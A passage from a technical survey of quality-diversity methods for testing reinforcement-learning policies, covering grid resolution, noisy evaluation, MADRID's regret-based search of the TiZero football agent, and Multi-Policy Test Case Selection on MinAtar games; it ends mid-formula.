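After choosing the axes, the tester has to decide how finely to divide them. Three invented crashes in Lunar Lander show the effect of this choice. In crash A, the craft touches down at position 0.422 with a vertical speed of −0.70 and tips over. Crash B is nearly identical, at 0.427 and −0.692. In crash C, the craft hits the ground hard, at 0.55 and −1.15. Three grids with the same ranges as before, −1 to 1 for position and −3 to 0 for speed, sort the crashes as follows:

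| Grid | Number of cells | Size of a cell | Average tests per cell, out of 5,000 | Crashes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 0.4 × 0.6 | 200 | one of the three |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 0.04 × 0.06 | 2 | C, and either A or B |
| 500 × 500 | 250,000 | 0.004 × 0.006 | 0.02 | all three |

The coarse grid loses a crash of a different kind, while the fine grid stores the same crash twice and removes nearly all competition between tests. If 5,000 tests were spread evenly over the fine grid's 250,000 cells, only about 50 would land in a cell that already held a test. The archive would accept almost everything, including easy tests, and would hardly differ from a log. On the 50 × 50 grid, about 2,840 of the 5,000 would land in an occupied cell. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) raises the same concern that a large number of cells may weaken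 the pressure to improve.

Very large cells cause a different problem, because an altered copy tends to fall into its parent's cell and the search has trouble moving across the grid. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021) compared grids of 100 × 100 and 500 × 500 cells on two artificial problems. MAP-Elites and CMA-ME, a search that adapts the direction and size of its changes, both covered more on the finer grid, but one variant of MAP-Elites covered less. CMA-ME was about level with MAP-Elites on the coarse grid and better on the fine one.

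*Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) suggests the opposite. It compared much smaller grids and found that 5 × 5 was likely to give better results than 7 × 7, which was likely to give better results than 9 × 9. However, the 5 × 5 grid had especially poor coverage on one of the robots.

The budget may be one reason for the disagreement. Earlier CMA-ME experiments used the 500 × 500 grid because they ran 2.5 million evaluations, or 10 per cell. A tester with 5,000 episodes would get the same ratio from a grid of about 22 × 22. The 50 × 50 grid of Mazouni and colleagues is therefore fairly fine-grained for its budget, but not unreasonably so.

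Adding axes makes the choice much harder, because each new axis multiplies the number of cells by its number of intervals. Fifty intervals for each of the lander's eight state values would give about 39 trillion cells. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (2016) introduces a technique that lets the user fix the number of cells and spreads them evenly over any number of dimensions. Feiden and Garcke used it for their 1,001 cells. The archive stays small, but in many dimensions each cell becomes very wide. With 2,500 cells, a typical cell spans 2% of each axis in two dimensions and about 38% in eight. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes that a solution then has to change a lot to reach a different cell.

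The tester can let the grid's resolution change during the search. Mouret and Clune also built a version of MAP-Elites that starts with large cells and subdivides them after a set number of evaluations. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes another variant that periodically moves the cell borders to where the solutions are and makes the grid finer over time. In a test archive, this would put more cells where landings are common, and rare landings might have to share a cell.

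Coverage figures can't be compared between grids with different axes or resolutions. For example, crashes A, B and C fill 4% of the coarse grid but 0.001% of the fine one. For this reason, Feiden and Garcke didn't use coverage to compare descriptors, and instead compared the best solution each descriptor led to.

### Four descriptor pairs on Bipedal Walker

Mazouni and colleagues tested how much the choice of descriptor matters when the solutions are test cases. They combined their measurements for Bipedal Walker into four pairs and built a grid from each pair. They then ran the same methods on all four grids and compared the results with random testing.

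MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with every pair. Its gain was 11.5% with the least favourable pair, compared with 30% in the main experiment. Novelty Search's results varied far more, from 90% more failures than random testing with one pair to about 20% fewer with another.

They attribute the difference to the role of quality. MAP-Elites selects for lower reward whatever the axes are, so the tests that serve as parents become harder over time. Novelty Search selects only for behaviour that is unusual on the chosen axes, which can lead it to falls, or to odd but safe ways of walking if those look more unusual.

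This account is convincing, but part of the steadiness comes from MAP-Elites starting with 1,000 random tests, which cannot depend on the descriptor. If all of its gain came from the other 4,000 tests, those tests did between 14% and 38% better than random ones. That range is still much narrower than Novelty Search's, so the random start explains only a small part of the difference.

The experiment also does not show how bad a descriptor can be before MAP-Elites performs worse. All four pairs were meaningful measurements that people had designed for this robot. A control with random cells, like Feiden and Garcke's, would show how much of the 11.5% to 30% comes from the descriptor and how much from repeatedly altering hard tests.

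On this task, a good descriptor helped find more failures but did not demonstrably help find more kinds of failure, which is what the descriptor is for. MAP-Elites filled about 8% more cells than random testing with two of the pairs and about the same number with the other two, and none of the pairs clearly increased the number of cells with a failure.

### When the same test ends differently

This assumes a fixed random seed. For tasks where the outcome varies from run to run, *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) treats the score f and the descriptor d as draws from two probability distributions. The elite of a cell should then be the solution with the highest expected score among those whose expected descriptor lies in that cell.

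Estimating expected values takes many runs. If the lander fails after a certain push 10% of the time, it has a 0.9^4, or about 0.66, chance of passing four runs in a row, so four passes are weak evidence that the push is safe. A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 if the lander fails only 1% of the time.

It is also unclear where the test belongs on the grid when its runs end differently. For example, nine runs out of ten might touch down gently at position 0.02 with a speed of −0.25, while the tenth hits the ground at 0.74 with a speed of −2.05.

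| How the tester places the test | Position | Speed | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a single run, nine times out of ten | 0.02 | −0.25 | (25, 45) |
| By a single run, one time out of ten | 0.74 | −2.05 | (43, 15) |
| By the mean of the ten runs | 0.092 | −0.43 | (27, 42) |
| By the median of the ten runs | 0.02 | −0.25 | (25, 45) |

The mean puts the test in a cell where none of its runs landed, while the median puts it where most of them did, but that position doesn't show the crash. A tester who uses either should also store the share of runs that failed.

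Chance affects the score as well. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 250 on nine out of ten runs of an easy test, but on the tenth the lander tips over after touching down and the policy gets −50. The descriptor records only the first contact, so all ten runs fall in the same cell. That cell already holds a harder test, on which the policy always earns 40. If the search tries 20 such easy tests, once each, there is a 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, chance that the lander tips over on at least one. That test then replaces the harder one and keeps the cell until the policy earns less than −50 on another test in the same cell.

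*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) calls solutions like this "lucky". (In testing, the policy was the unlucky one.) An elite that got its place by luck can only lose it to an even luckier one, so the scores in the archive become increasingly unrealistic. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls a collection whose members may be in the wrong cells an "illusory archive". AIhub's *Benchmarking quality-diversity algorithms on neuroevolution for reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that, in work on evolving policies, researchers found that randomness in reinforcement learning tasks aggravates the problem and makes the usual archive metrics less meaningful.

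A crash that happened only once is still useful to a tester, whereas a robot designer has no use for a controller that walked fast once by accident. The crash shows that the policy can crash from that start, and anyone who saved the seed can replay it. The archive is misleading only if the tester reads it as a map of how often the policy fails. But missing a failure is harmful however the tester reads the archive. A test that the policy fails 90% of the time may pass on its only run, get a high reward and leave no record in the archive.

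### What repeated runs cost

Running every test several times is the obvious remedy, but it quickly uses up the budget. With 5,000 episodes and 32 runs per test, a tester can try only 156 different tests. Mazouni and colleagues used 1,000 tests just for the random start of MAP-Elites.

Flageat and colleagues compared several ways of allocating the runs, giving each method 1,024 per round. The tasks involved a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and the four-legged ant.

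| Method | How it spends 1,024 runs per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MAP-Elites | 1,024 new candidates, one run each | among the worst on every task |
| Fixed sampling | 32 new candidates, 32 runs each | good when only the descriptor is noisy, but explores too little on harder tasks |
| Archive sampling | re-runs every stored solution, then tries new ones with what is left | among the best, but too expensive for large archives |
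| Adaptive sampling | re-runs an elite whenever a new candidate challenges it and loses | good on the arm, poor on more complex tasks |
| Deep-Grid | 1,024 new candidates, one run each, with 32 solutions stored per cell | good unless the noise in the descriptor is large compared with a cell |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | a quarter on re-testing elites, the rest on new candidates | level with the best method on each task, and ahead of all others on the ant |

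Archive sampling stores two solutions per cell, so on a grid of 1,024 cells it may have to re-run 2,048 solutions each round, which is twice the whole budget. Flageat and colleagues therefore could not use it on two of the tasks.

Deep-Grid needs no repeated runs. Any new solution can enter its cell and replace an old one, even if it scores worse, so a lucky result does not last long. A solution that reliably does well will have similar descendants that keep returning to the same cell. However, Flageat and Cully point out that this makes it hard for the method to settle on the best solutions.

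Flageat and colleagues propose Extract-MAP-Elites, which takes some elites out of the archive, runs them again, adds the new results to the old ones and reinserts the elites, in another cell if necessary. Each cell also keeps up to eight solutions, so a replacement is ready when an elite moves away. Of the methods in the table, it looks like the best starting point for a tester, since the computation it needs doesn't depend on the size of the archive. But all of these experiments evolved policies, and the methods rank solutions by expected score, which in a test suite would favour tests that are hard on average over tests that rarely fail but fail badly.

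Checking a finished archive requires extra runs. Flageat and Cully re-run each elite 512 times, take the median score and descriptor, and sort the elites into a new, "corrected" archive. For 1,000 elites this comes to 512,000 runs, which would take about 108 days at the speed of Kang and colleagues' random tests in CARLA. A tester could reduce this number by re-running only the failures. If a search of 5,000 tests found 80 failures, re-running each one 32 times would add 2,560 episodes and give a rough failure rate for each. This would still miss any test that often fails but happened to pass the first time.

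### Using the runs themselves as a descriptor

Feiden and Garcke note that occupancy measures from repeated runs can be meaningfully pooled into one descriptor. For the lander that crashes one time in ten, the mean landing position describes no actual landing, but the pooled distribution would correctly contain nine parts gentle landing and one part crash. They suggest that pooling could reduce the problem of lucky runs, though they didn't test it. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis warn that in very random environments such a descriptor may need many episodes to be accurate.

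Mazouni and colleagues address both problems in their 2026 article on fault diversity. Their general-purpose descriptor is designed for testing policies and is derived from repeated runs. Betten and colleagues also use a general descriptor, based on how much the observations vary and how unpredictable the actions are.

The 2026 article also examines how sensitive the results are to the descriptor and to the number of runs per test. It concludes that archive-based testing doesn't necessarily need knowledge of the task. If this holds up on other tasks, testers would no longer risk choosing a bad pair by hand, like the one that left Novelty Search 20% behind random testing. But they would have to run each test several times. At five runs per test, a budget of 5,000 episodes covers 1,000 tests, fewer than one for every two cells of a 50 × 50 grid.

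## Scenario archives that compare an agent with reference policies

A tester has to run the episode to learn where a lander touches down or how often a walker visits each state. An archive can also sort tests by the situation the tester sets up, such as the ball's position at the start of a football scenario. The tester then knows a test's cell before the agent acts, and chance can change the test's score between runs but not its cell.

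However, such a grid doesn't separate behaviours. If a football agent can fail in two ways from the same ball position, both failures compete for one cell and the archive keeps only one. A full grid is also less informative, because the tester can fill any empty cell by placing the ball there.

### A robot that guesses what its user wants

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used MAP-Elites to fill a grid of this type. They tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick toward one of two bottles on a table. The robot has to work out which bottle the person wants and help the arm reach it. It does this with a hand-written planning algorithm, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

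A test case sets the positions of the bottles and the movements of a simulated user. The user steers through five points on a straight line to the correct bottle, and the test shifts each point sideways by up to 5 cm. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. One axis of the grid is the distance between the bottles, in 25 intervals. The other is the user's inaccuracy, in 100 intervals, which is √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where d₁ to d₅ are the five shifts. For example, shifts of 3, 4, 0, 0 and 0 cm give an inaccuracy of 5 cm.

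Each of the three methods was run five times, with 10,000 scenarios per run. CMA-ES is an optimiser that looks for the single worst scenario and ignores variety. The last column gives the mean score of the filled cells in the grid.

| Method | Cells filled | Average time in a filled cell |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 7.1 s |
| Random sampling | 48.4% | 6.4 s |
| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7.6 s |

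Random sampling missed many cells because five random shifts rarely add up to a very accurate or very inaccurate user. The inaccuracy is usually between 5 and 8 cm. An inaccuracy below 1 cm requires all five shifts to be tiny, which happens in about one in 19,000 scenarios. A tester could avoid this problem by choosing the inaccuracy first and then drawing shifts that produce it. With axes like these, evolutionary search isn't really necessary for filling the grid, and its main use is to find the hardest test in each cell.

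Fontaine and Nikolaidis found the failures they expected when the user was inaccurate or the bottles were close together. In the hardest tests, the robot also failed unexpectedly with an almost perfect user if one bottle stood right behind the other. It reached the front bottle on its way to the back one and stopped there, while the user was still steering towards the back one.

They traced this to the algorithm's cost function, which drops near any bottle and makes the robot overconfident that it has found the right one. When they removed that drop, the robot reached the correct bottle. The simulated user also contributed to the failure by pushing the joystick only weakly when the arm was close to the next point. A user who pushed as hard as possible could free the arm. Testers rarely trace a failure back to its fault like this, and it helped that the algorithm was readable code and not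 a neural network.

The grid did not show that the alignment of the bottles mattered, because two bottles side by side and two in a line can be equally far apart and so share a cell. A cell with a failure shows that some arrangement at that distance causes one, but somebody has to replay the test to see what is special about that arrangement. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding an axis for alignment and running the search again.

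### Predicting the agent to save simulation

Running the agent usually takes the most computation, so a later method replaces many of the runs with predictions. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network (the surrogate model) to predict what a fixed agent will do in a new environment. MAP-Elites or a similar search first fills a temporary archive using only these predictions. The real agent then runs in a selection of those environments, the results go into the real archive, and the surrogate model trains on them before the next round.

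One of the agents tested was a policy trained by reinforcement learning to find its way through mazes. The surrogate model predicts how often the agent will visit each square, and uses that to predict the length of its path. The grid has the number of wall squares (situation) on one axis and the average path length (behaviour) on the other. The new method needed about 33,930 mazes to reach the total score that MAP-Elites reached with 100,000. Each maze took 50 episodes, so this saved about 3.3 million episodes. The predicted path lengths were wrong by 97 steps on average, on a scale that ends at 648, so a test enters the real archive only after the real agent has run it.

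A maze scores 1 if it has a route to the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so a solvable maze always replaces an unsolvable one. A path length of 648 means the agent never reached the goal. If a maze with that path length is solvable, the agent could have avoided the failure. In one example, the maze has very few walls, but the agent gets stuck in the top half.

Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied the idea to the joystick task again, using a model that predicts the movements of both the human and the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had concluded from their archive that the robot works efficiently when the user is nearly perfect and the bottles are far apart. The new search found failures under those same conditions, with the same number of simulated scenarios. If the hardest known test in a cell is easy, the search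 may just not have found the hard ones yet.

The surrogate model made the search slower in the joystick task, where a scenario lasts a few seconds and training the model takes more time than it saves. It saved time in a second task, in which a person and a robot label packages together and a scenario takes a couple of minutes. Some of the failures in that task came from a small error in the simulator's file describing the robot, which put certain objects out of reach although the real arm could reach them. Bhatt and colleagues fixed the error and recreated four failure scenarios with a real robot to show that these were not artefacts of the simulation.

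### Who was first

Mazouni and colleagues call their 2024 paper the first reformulation of policy testing as quality-diversity optimisation. They don't cite any of this earlier work, nor the 2023 workshop paper *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* by Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues. That paper presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a trained football team plays badly.

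| Work | Year | Agent under test | Axes | Test that wins a cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis | 2020 | hand-written robot assistant | situation | longest time to finish |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 2022 | trained maze agent, among others | one situation, one behaviour | any solvable maze |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 2023 | trained football team | situation and opponent | largest gap to another policy |
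| Mazouni and colleagues | 2024 | three trained policies | behaviour | lowest reward |

The 2024 claim to be first is therefore too broad, because testers had already used quality-diversity search on a trained policy in 2022 and to look for a trained policy's mistakes in 2023. The 2024 work added a grid based entirely on the behaviour of the policy under test, an oracle that marks each test as passed or failed, and a comparison with a fuzzer made for trained policies. The 2024 method also works without a reference policy, whereas MADRID needs at least one.

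### The football team and its grid

MADRID tests TiZero, a policy that Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained to play Google Research Football, a video game with realistic physics. In full eleven-a-side matches, TiZero controls the ten outfield players, and simple rules control the goalkeeper. It trained first on easy situations close to the opponent's goal, moved up through ten levels of difficulty, and then played against earlier copies of itself. Training took about 40 days on hundreds of processors, though Samvelyan and colleagues give 45 days. In October 2022, TiZero ranked first on a public platform where football agents compete.

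The full study, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), has the same title as the workshop paper. A test case, which they call a level, consists of starting positions for the 20 outfield players and the ball, or 42 coordinates. The search alters a level by adding a little random noise to the positions. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, whereas a whole match lasts 3,000 steps.

Two axes of the grid give the position of the ball, dividing the pitch into 160 areas. The third axis lists 51 *reference policies*, the players the testers compare with TiZero. Of these, 48 are versions of TiZero saved at different points in training, and three are bots that come with the game, set to easy, medium and hard. The archive therefore has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells. Among levels with the ball in a cell's area, the cell holds the one on which TiZero does worst compared with the cell's reference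 policy.

### Regret as the score of a test

MADRID doesn't score a level by how badly TiZero does on it, since some starting positions are hopeless for anyone. It uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible result and the result TiZero gets:

Regret(θ) = V(π*, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

Here θ is the level and π_T is TiZero. V(A, B) is the expected result for policy A when it plays against policy B from that level, and π* is the policy that would do best. Nobody has π*, so MADRID replaces it with a reference policy π_R:

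Estimated regret(θ, π_R) = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

Both terms use the same starting positions, opponent (TiZero) and side of the pitch, and differ only in which policy controls that side. A run counts as +1 if that side scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. The same shot can go in on one run and miss on the next, so Samvelyan and colleagues average over four repetitions.

In an invented example, the red team has the ball just outside the blue team's penalty area, and TiZero plays blue throughout. An earlier version of TiZero plays red four times, and then TiZero itself plays red.

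| Run | Earlier version plays red | TiZero plays red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. The value can also be 1 if the reference policy always scores where TiZero never does, or if it always draws where TiZero always concedes. The largest possible value is 2.

If these averages were the exact expected results, the true regret would be at least 1, because no reference policy can do better on average than the best possible policy, so V(π_R, π_T) is at most V(π*, π_T). If the best possible policy averaged 0.9 as red, for example, the true regret would be 1.15. A stronger reference policy brings the estimate closer to the true value, but even a weak one can reveal a mistake if it handles that situation well.

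Comparing the agent with a reference policy gives the tester evidence that the scenario was solvable, which a failure alone does not. The earlier version of TiZero started from the same positions against the same opponent and did better, so a better result was possible. If red would lose the ball and concede whatever it did, both terms would be −1 and the regret would be 0. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), notes this as a general advantage of regret. An archive that keeps the lowest-reward start in each cell tends to favour unsolvable starts, because one from which every policy crashes could occupy a cell indefinitely.

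However, TiZero can play badly and still have zero regret, because the reference policy may make the same mistake. This is quite likely when the reference policy is an earlier version of the same agent.

### What four repetitions leave to chance

The lower bound applies to expected results, which four runs estimate only roughly. Suppose the reference policy is an exact copy of TiZero and, from a certain level, the red side scores in half of the runs and nobody scores in the other half. The copy is no better than the original, but with four runs each, the estimated regret will be at least 0.75 about 3.5% of the time. If the search tries 30 such levels in one cell, there is a 66% chance that at least one reaches 0.75. The archive keeps levels whose regret was overestimated by chance, so the reported scores are probably too high.

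Samvelyan and colleagues don't report re-running the finished archive to correct for this, so their figures are values from the search, and the levels with high regret are strong candidates for avoidable mistakes. A single level is convincing evidence of an avoidable mistake if the reference policy keeps winning from it over many replays.

### How much regret the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods. One draws random levels and keeps no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero is on average slightly better than the reference policies on random levels. The other method also draws levels at random but keeps the best one in each cell. It did about as well as MADRID early on and then fell behind, because it never alters the hard levels it has already found.

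Comparing the two archives is more informative than comparing MADRID with the random method that has no archive. Both archives keep the highest of many noisy values, so luck raises both results, though perhaps not equally. The random method reports an ordinary average, so part of MADRID's lead over it would appear even if all the policies were equally good.

On the levels in MADRID's final archive, the reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of runs. Most of the other runs ended without a goal, which Samvelyan attributes in the thesis to the randomness of the game. TiZero might also have scored from those positions, so the scoring rate alone doesn't prove much, but a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero on about 90% of the levels.

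The highest value mentioned is 1.75, in one cell of the layer for checkpoint 48. With four repetitions, only two combinations give this value. Either the reference policy scored all four times and TiZero, playing in its place, conceded three times, or the reference policy scored three times and TiZero conceded all four times.

High-regret levels occurred all over the pitch, but regret was highest when the ball was close to the goal that the reference policy was attacking. The replays show that TiZero finishes badly there. The short episodes probably also contribute to this pattern, because only goals count and a mistake in midfield may not lead to a goal within 128 steps.

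Regret also tended to be higher when the reference policy was a later version of TiZero. The three bots exposed about as much regret as versions from the middle of training. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that stronger reference policies can expose more severe weaknesses, which fits the lower bound. The trend is still a little odd, since the latest versions are presumably the most similar to the finished TiZero and should have the fewest advantages over it. Luck could explain part of the high regret, as could real differences between versions that are about equally strong overall but good at different things. Replaying the levels would help to separate these explanations.

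### Eleven weaknesses

To find out what was going wrong, Samvelyan and colleagues watched the levels with the highest regret and described eleven weaknesses.

| What TiZero did | What the reference policy did |
|---|---|
| Passed to a teammate who was clearly offside | Kept the ball, ran towards the goal and scored |
| Shot into its own goal | Counterattacked from the same position, often scoring |
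| Shot from a narrow angle | Moved to a better position first |
| Shot while sprinting | Stopped sprinting before the shot |
| Waited before shooting and lost the ball | Shot at once |
| Shot when a teammate was better placed | Passed to the teammate |
| Turned away from a ball it could have reached before the goalkeeper | Ran to the ball and scored |
| Ran back and forth with the ball | Attacked the goal |
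| Ran back with the whole team, leaving one attacker alone | Moved the attacker to a better position |
| Left an attacker room to shoot | Closed the attacker down |
| Failed to stop a slow opponent with three defenders | Walked past the defenders and scored |

Six of the eleven concern shooting, passing or reaching the ball in attack, counting the offside pass but not the own goals. Lin and colleagues included markers for potentially offside teammates in TiZero's observations, so the offside passes must result from what the policy learned to do with that information.

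The slow opponent shows that regret can also expose bad defending. TiZero always sprints and plays both sides in the second term of the formula, so its defenders face a slow attacker only when a reference policy takes over the attack. The regret then rises because of a weakness in TiZero's defence, although the formula compares two attacking teams.

Some of these eleven weaknesses may have the same cause. TiZero sprints all the time, which explains the poor shots on the run and, according to Samvelyan and colleagues, also makes it weak against slow opponents. One such fault could fill many cells, since an attacker can sprint before shooting from almost anywhere near the goal. The archive groups levels by ball position, so a person still has to watch them to see which failures have the same cause.

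The choice of reference policies affected which weaknesses were found. When the references were bots, the most common problem was that TiZero waited too long to shoot. The bots also consistently passed to better-placed teammates, which TiZero was reluctant to do. This suggests that simple players built differently are worth including even if they are weaker overall, because they are less likely to share the tested policy's habits.

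It is unclear how much these weaknesses matter in real matches, because the search places players anywhere on the pitch, including in arrangements that may never occur in normal play. TiZero's slight advantage on random levels also shows that the archived levels are exceptions. In the thesis, Samvelyan calls them "surprising blind spots" in an otherwise competent agent and argues that testers should search for such cases during development, not just at the end. The obvious next step is to train TiZero further on these levels and see whether the mistakes disappear, but the study left this to future work.

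MADRID also needs a lot of computation. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs. The method doesn't require access to the internals of the policy under test, but it needs other policies that can play the same game. Developers can easily get these by saving copies of their policy during training. Samvelyan and colleagues had to get theirs from one of TiZero's developers. An outside tester who can't get saved copies could still start with the bots.

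## Selecting a reusable test suite with many policies

MADRID's archive covers the weaknesses of one team. If the developers retrain TiZero, they have to repeat the eight-day search to find where the new version fails. The archives of Mazouni and colleagues have the same limitation. But developers rarely train just one policy. They try different settings, and chance events during training produce policies that behave differently even when the settings are the same.

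Betten and colleagues therefore want a test suite that exposes the common weaknesses of any policy for a task, so that developers can build it once and run it on every new policy. They call such tests "policy-agnostic". In September 2025, they presented their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), at a software-testing conference. MPTCS uses a group of trained policies, called *selection policies*, to judge each candidate test. It looks for tests that most of them fail and at least one passes, and it keeps the hardest such test of each kind.

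### How the policies judge a candidate

MPTCS takes its candidates from some other method of generating tests. For each candidate, it does the following:

1. Run every selection policy from the candidate's starting state, with the same random key each time.
2. Compute the descriptor from all these trajectories and look up the matching cell.
3. Compute the candidate's difficulty.
4. Put the candidate in the cell if it is more difficult than the test already there, and otherwise discard it.

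With m selection policies π_1 to π_m, the difficulty of a test x is

difficulty(x) = 1{at least one policy passes x} · (1/m) · Σ O(x, π_j), with j running from 1 to m

The oracle O returns 1 for a failure, so the sum divided by m is the share of policies that fail. The factor in front is 1 if at least one policy passes and 0 if none does. If three of five policies fail, the difficulty is 1 · 3/5 = 0.6. If all five fail, it is 0 · 5/5 = 0.

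Here is what happens when five invented candidates arrive one after another and all belong in the same, initially empty cell:

| Candidate | Policies that fail, out of 5 | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | enters the empty cell |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | discarded |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | replaces candidate 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | discarded, because it only equals candidate 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | discarded |

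Candidate 2 might be the hardest of the five or impossible, and MPTCS treats it like candidate 5, which every policy passes. An impossible start therefore can't keep a cell, whereas it can when the archive keeps the test with the lowest reward. MADRID uses regret for the same purpose but relies on averages over noisy runs. In MPTCS, a single pass proves that a test is solvable, because the test fixes the random key and the policies always take their most likely action.

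The score is coarse because 15 selection policies allow only 15 possible values, the highest being 14/15. A test that exactly one policy passes gets this highest score, so once it is in a cell, no later test can replace it.

A tester can apply MPTCS as a filter after another method has finished, or build it into an evolutionary search that creates new tests by altering those in the archive, selecting more difficult tests as parents more often.

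### A descriptor for a group of policies

Betten and colleagues wanted a grid that works for any task, so neither of its axes refers to anything specific like a landing speed.

One axis measures how differently the selection policies handle the test, using the average variance between the observations they receive. All the policies start from the same screen, so their observations differ only once they act differently. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. If three of five policies move the paddle left and two move it right, the square on the left holds the paddle in three observations and is empty in two, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A square that is the same in all five observations has a variance of zero.

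The other axis measures how unsure the policies are about what to do in the starting state. A policy's network gives each action a probability p(a), and the entropy of these probabilities is

H = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a)

Breakout has three actions. A policy's entropy is 0 if it puts all its probability on one action, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if it splits the probability evenly among all three. If three of five policies are certain and two are split evenly between left and right, the average entropy is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.69 + 0.69)/5 ≈ 0.28.

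Some regions of this grid have a fairly clear meaning. When a difficult test has low entropy, most of the policies failed despite being confident, which suggests that they misjudged the situation. In difficult tests with high entropy, the policies had no clear preference. But the grid only describes the policies as a group. If seven policies crash one way and seven another, the test's single cell doesn't show either kind of crash. Replacing some of the selection policies would also move tests to other cells, so testers can't compare archives built with different policies cell by cell.

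### Four small games and 35 policies

The experiments use four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. According to *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), the screen is a 10 × 10 grid, and the agent observes one layer of zeros and ones for each type of object. In Asterix, the player collects treasure and dies on touching an enemy. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, avoids enemies and must monitor its oxygen. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at approaching aliens. Breakout is the simplest of the four and has no randomness once the game is running.

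Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies for each game with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 million steps each. They ranked the policies by average reward over 1,000 episodes and assigned them alternately to a selection set and an evaluation set, starting with the best policy in the selection set. Most of the experiments use 15 selection policies. The failures of the 20 evaluation policies show whether the test suite is hard for policies that were not used to choose its tests.

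A policy fails a test if the game ends within the first ten steps, so the test measures only immediate survival. A Seaquest policy that avoids every threat but never rescues anyone would pass, as would one that dies on the eleventh step.

The candidates came from a genetic algorithm, which is a type of evolutionary search, and from the fuzzer MDPFuzz. The genetic algorithm began with at least 100 ordinary opening positions and ran for 1,000 generations. In each generation, it drew 200 parents from the archive and altered each part of the game state with a probability of 10%. This produced 200,000 candidates, and running each one with 15 selection policies took 3 million runs. Betten and colleagues ran MDPFuzz on their best policy until it had found at least 20,000 failures, then used MPTCS to filter them.

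### How much harder the tests became

As a baseline, Betten and colleagues selected tests that a single policy failed, drawing from the same candidates. They then tested the evaluation policies on both suites. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average failure rate was with MPTCS.

| Game | Candidates from the genetic algorithm | Candidates from MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | +23 | +5 |
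| Breakout | +15 | +17 |
| Seaquest | +14 | +11 |
| Space Invaders | +6 | +6 |

In Seaquest, for example, the evaluation policies failed 77.4% of the single-policy tests from the genetic algorithm and 91.7% of those that MPTCS selected. The gain in Space Invaders was small because a start that made one policy fail already made about 88% of the evaluation policies fail.

The Breakout figures suggest that unsolvable tests did not distort this comparison, although they could have, since every policy fails them and MPTCS excludes them. About 37% of the single-policy failures from MDPFuzz were tests that no selection policy could pass. The evaluation policies are about equally strong and would presumably fail nearly all of these too, so if the tests had counted, the average failure rate would have been at least about 37%, but it was 23.5%. The baseline rate must therefore cover only tests that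 some policy had passed, which fits Betten and colleagues' description of the baseline as confirmed solvable failures.

The MDPFuzz column is fairer to MPTCS because its candidates are closer to what a tester would get from an ordinary single-policy method. The genetic algorithm used the 15-policy archive as its population, so all its candidates descended from tests that were hard for many policies, which helped the single-policy suite. When Betten and colleagues let a single policy guide its own search instead, its Breakout tests made only about 25% of the evaluation policies fail, compared with 44% when they came from the archive-based search.

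However, a filter can only select from tests that the fuzzer generated. In Seaquest, the evaluation policies failed 60.7% of the tests that MPTCS selected from MDPFuzz's failures, compared with 91.7% of the tests in the genetic algorithm's suite. Using the score to guide the search seems to help more than applying it afterwards, although some of the gap may come from the different ways the two methods generate candidates.

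### How many policies are enough

Every selection policy has to run every candidate, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of policies. Betten and colleagues tried 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 15 and 20 policies and found that the tests became harder with each increase, but by smaller and smaller amounts. They connect this to the highest possible score, which is (m − 1)/m for m policies and rises by only 1/(m(m + 1)) when the tester adds one more. Going from 2 to 5 policies raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, while going from 15 to 20 raises it from 0.933 to 0.95 and requires a third more runs.

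A short calculation shows why the highest score matters for policies outside the selection set. Suppose a share p of all policies of this kind would fail a certain test, and the m selection policies are a random sample of them. The chance that exactly one of them passes, which gives the test the highest score, is

m · p^(m−1) · (1 − p)

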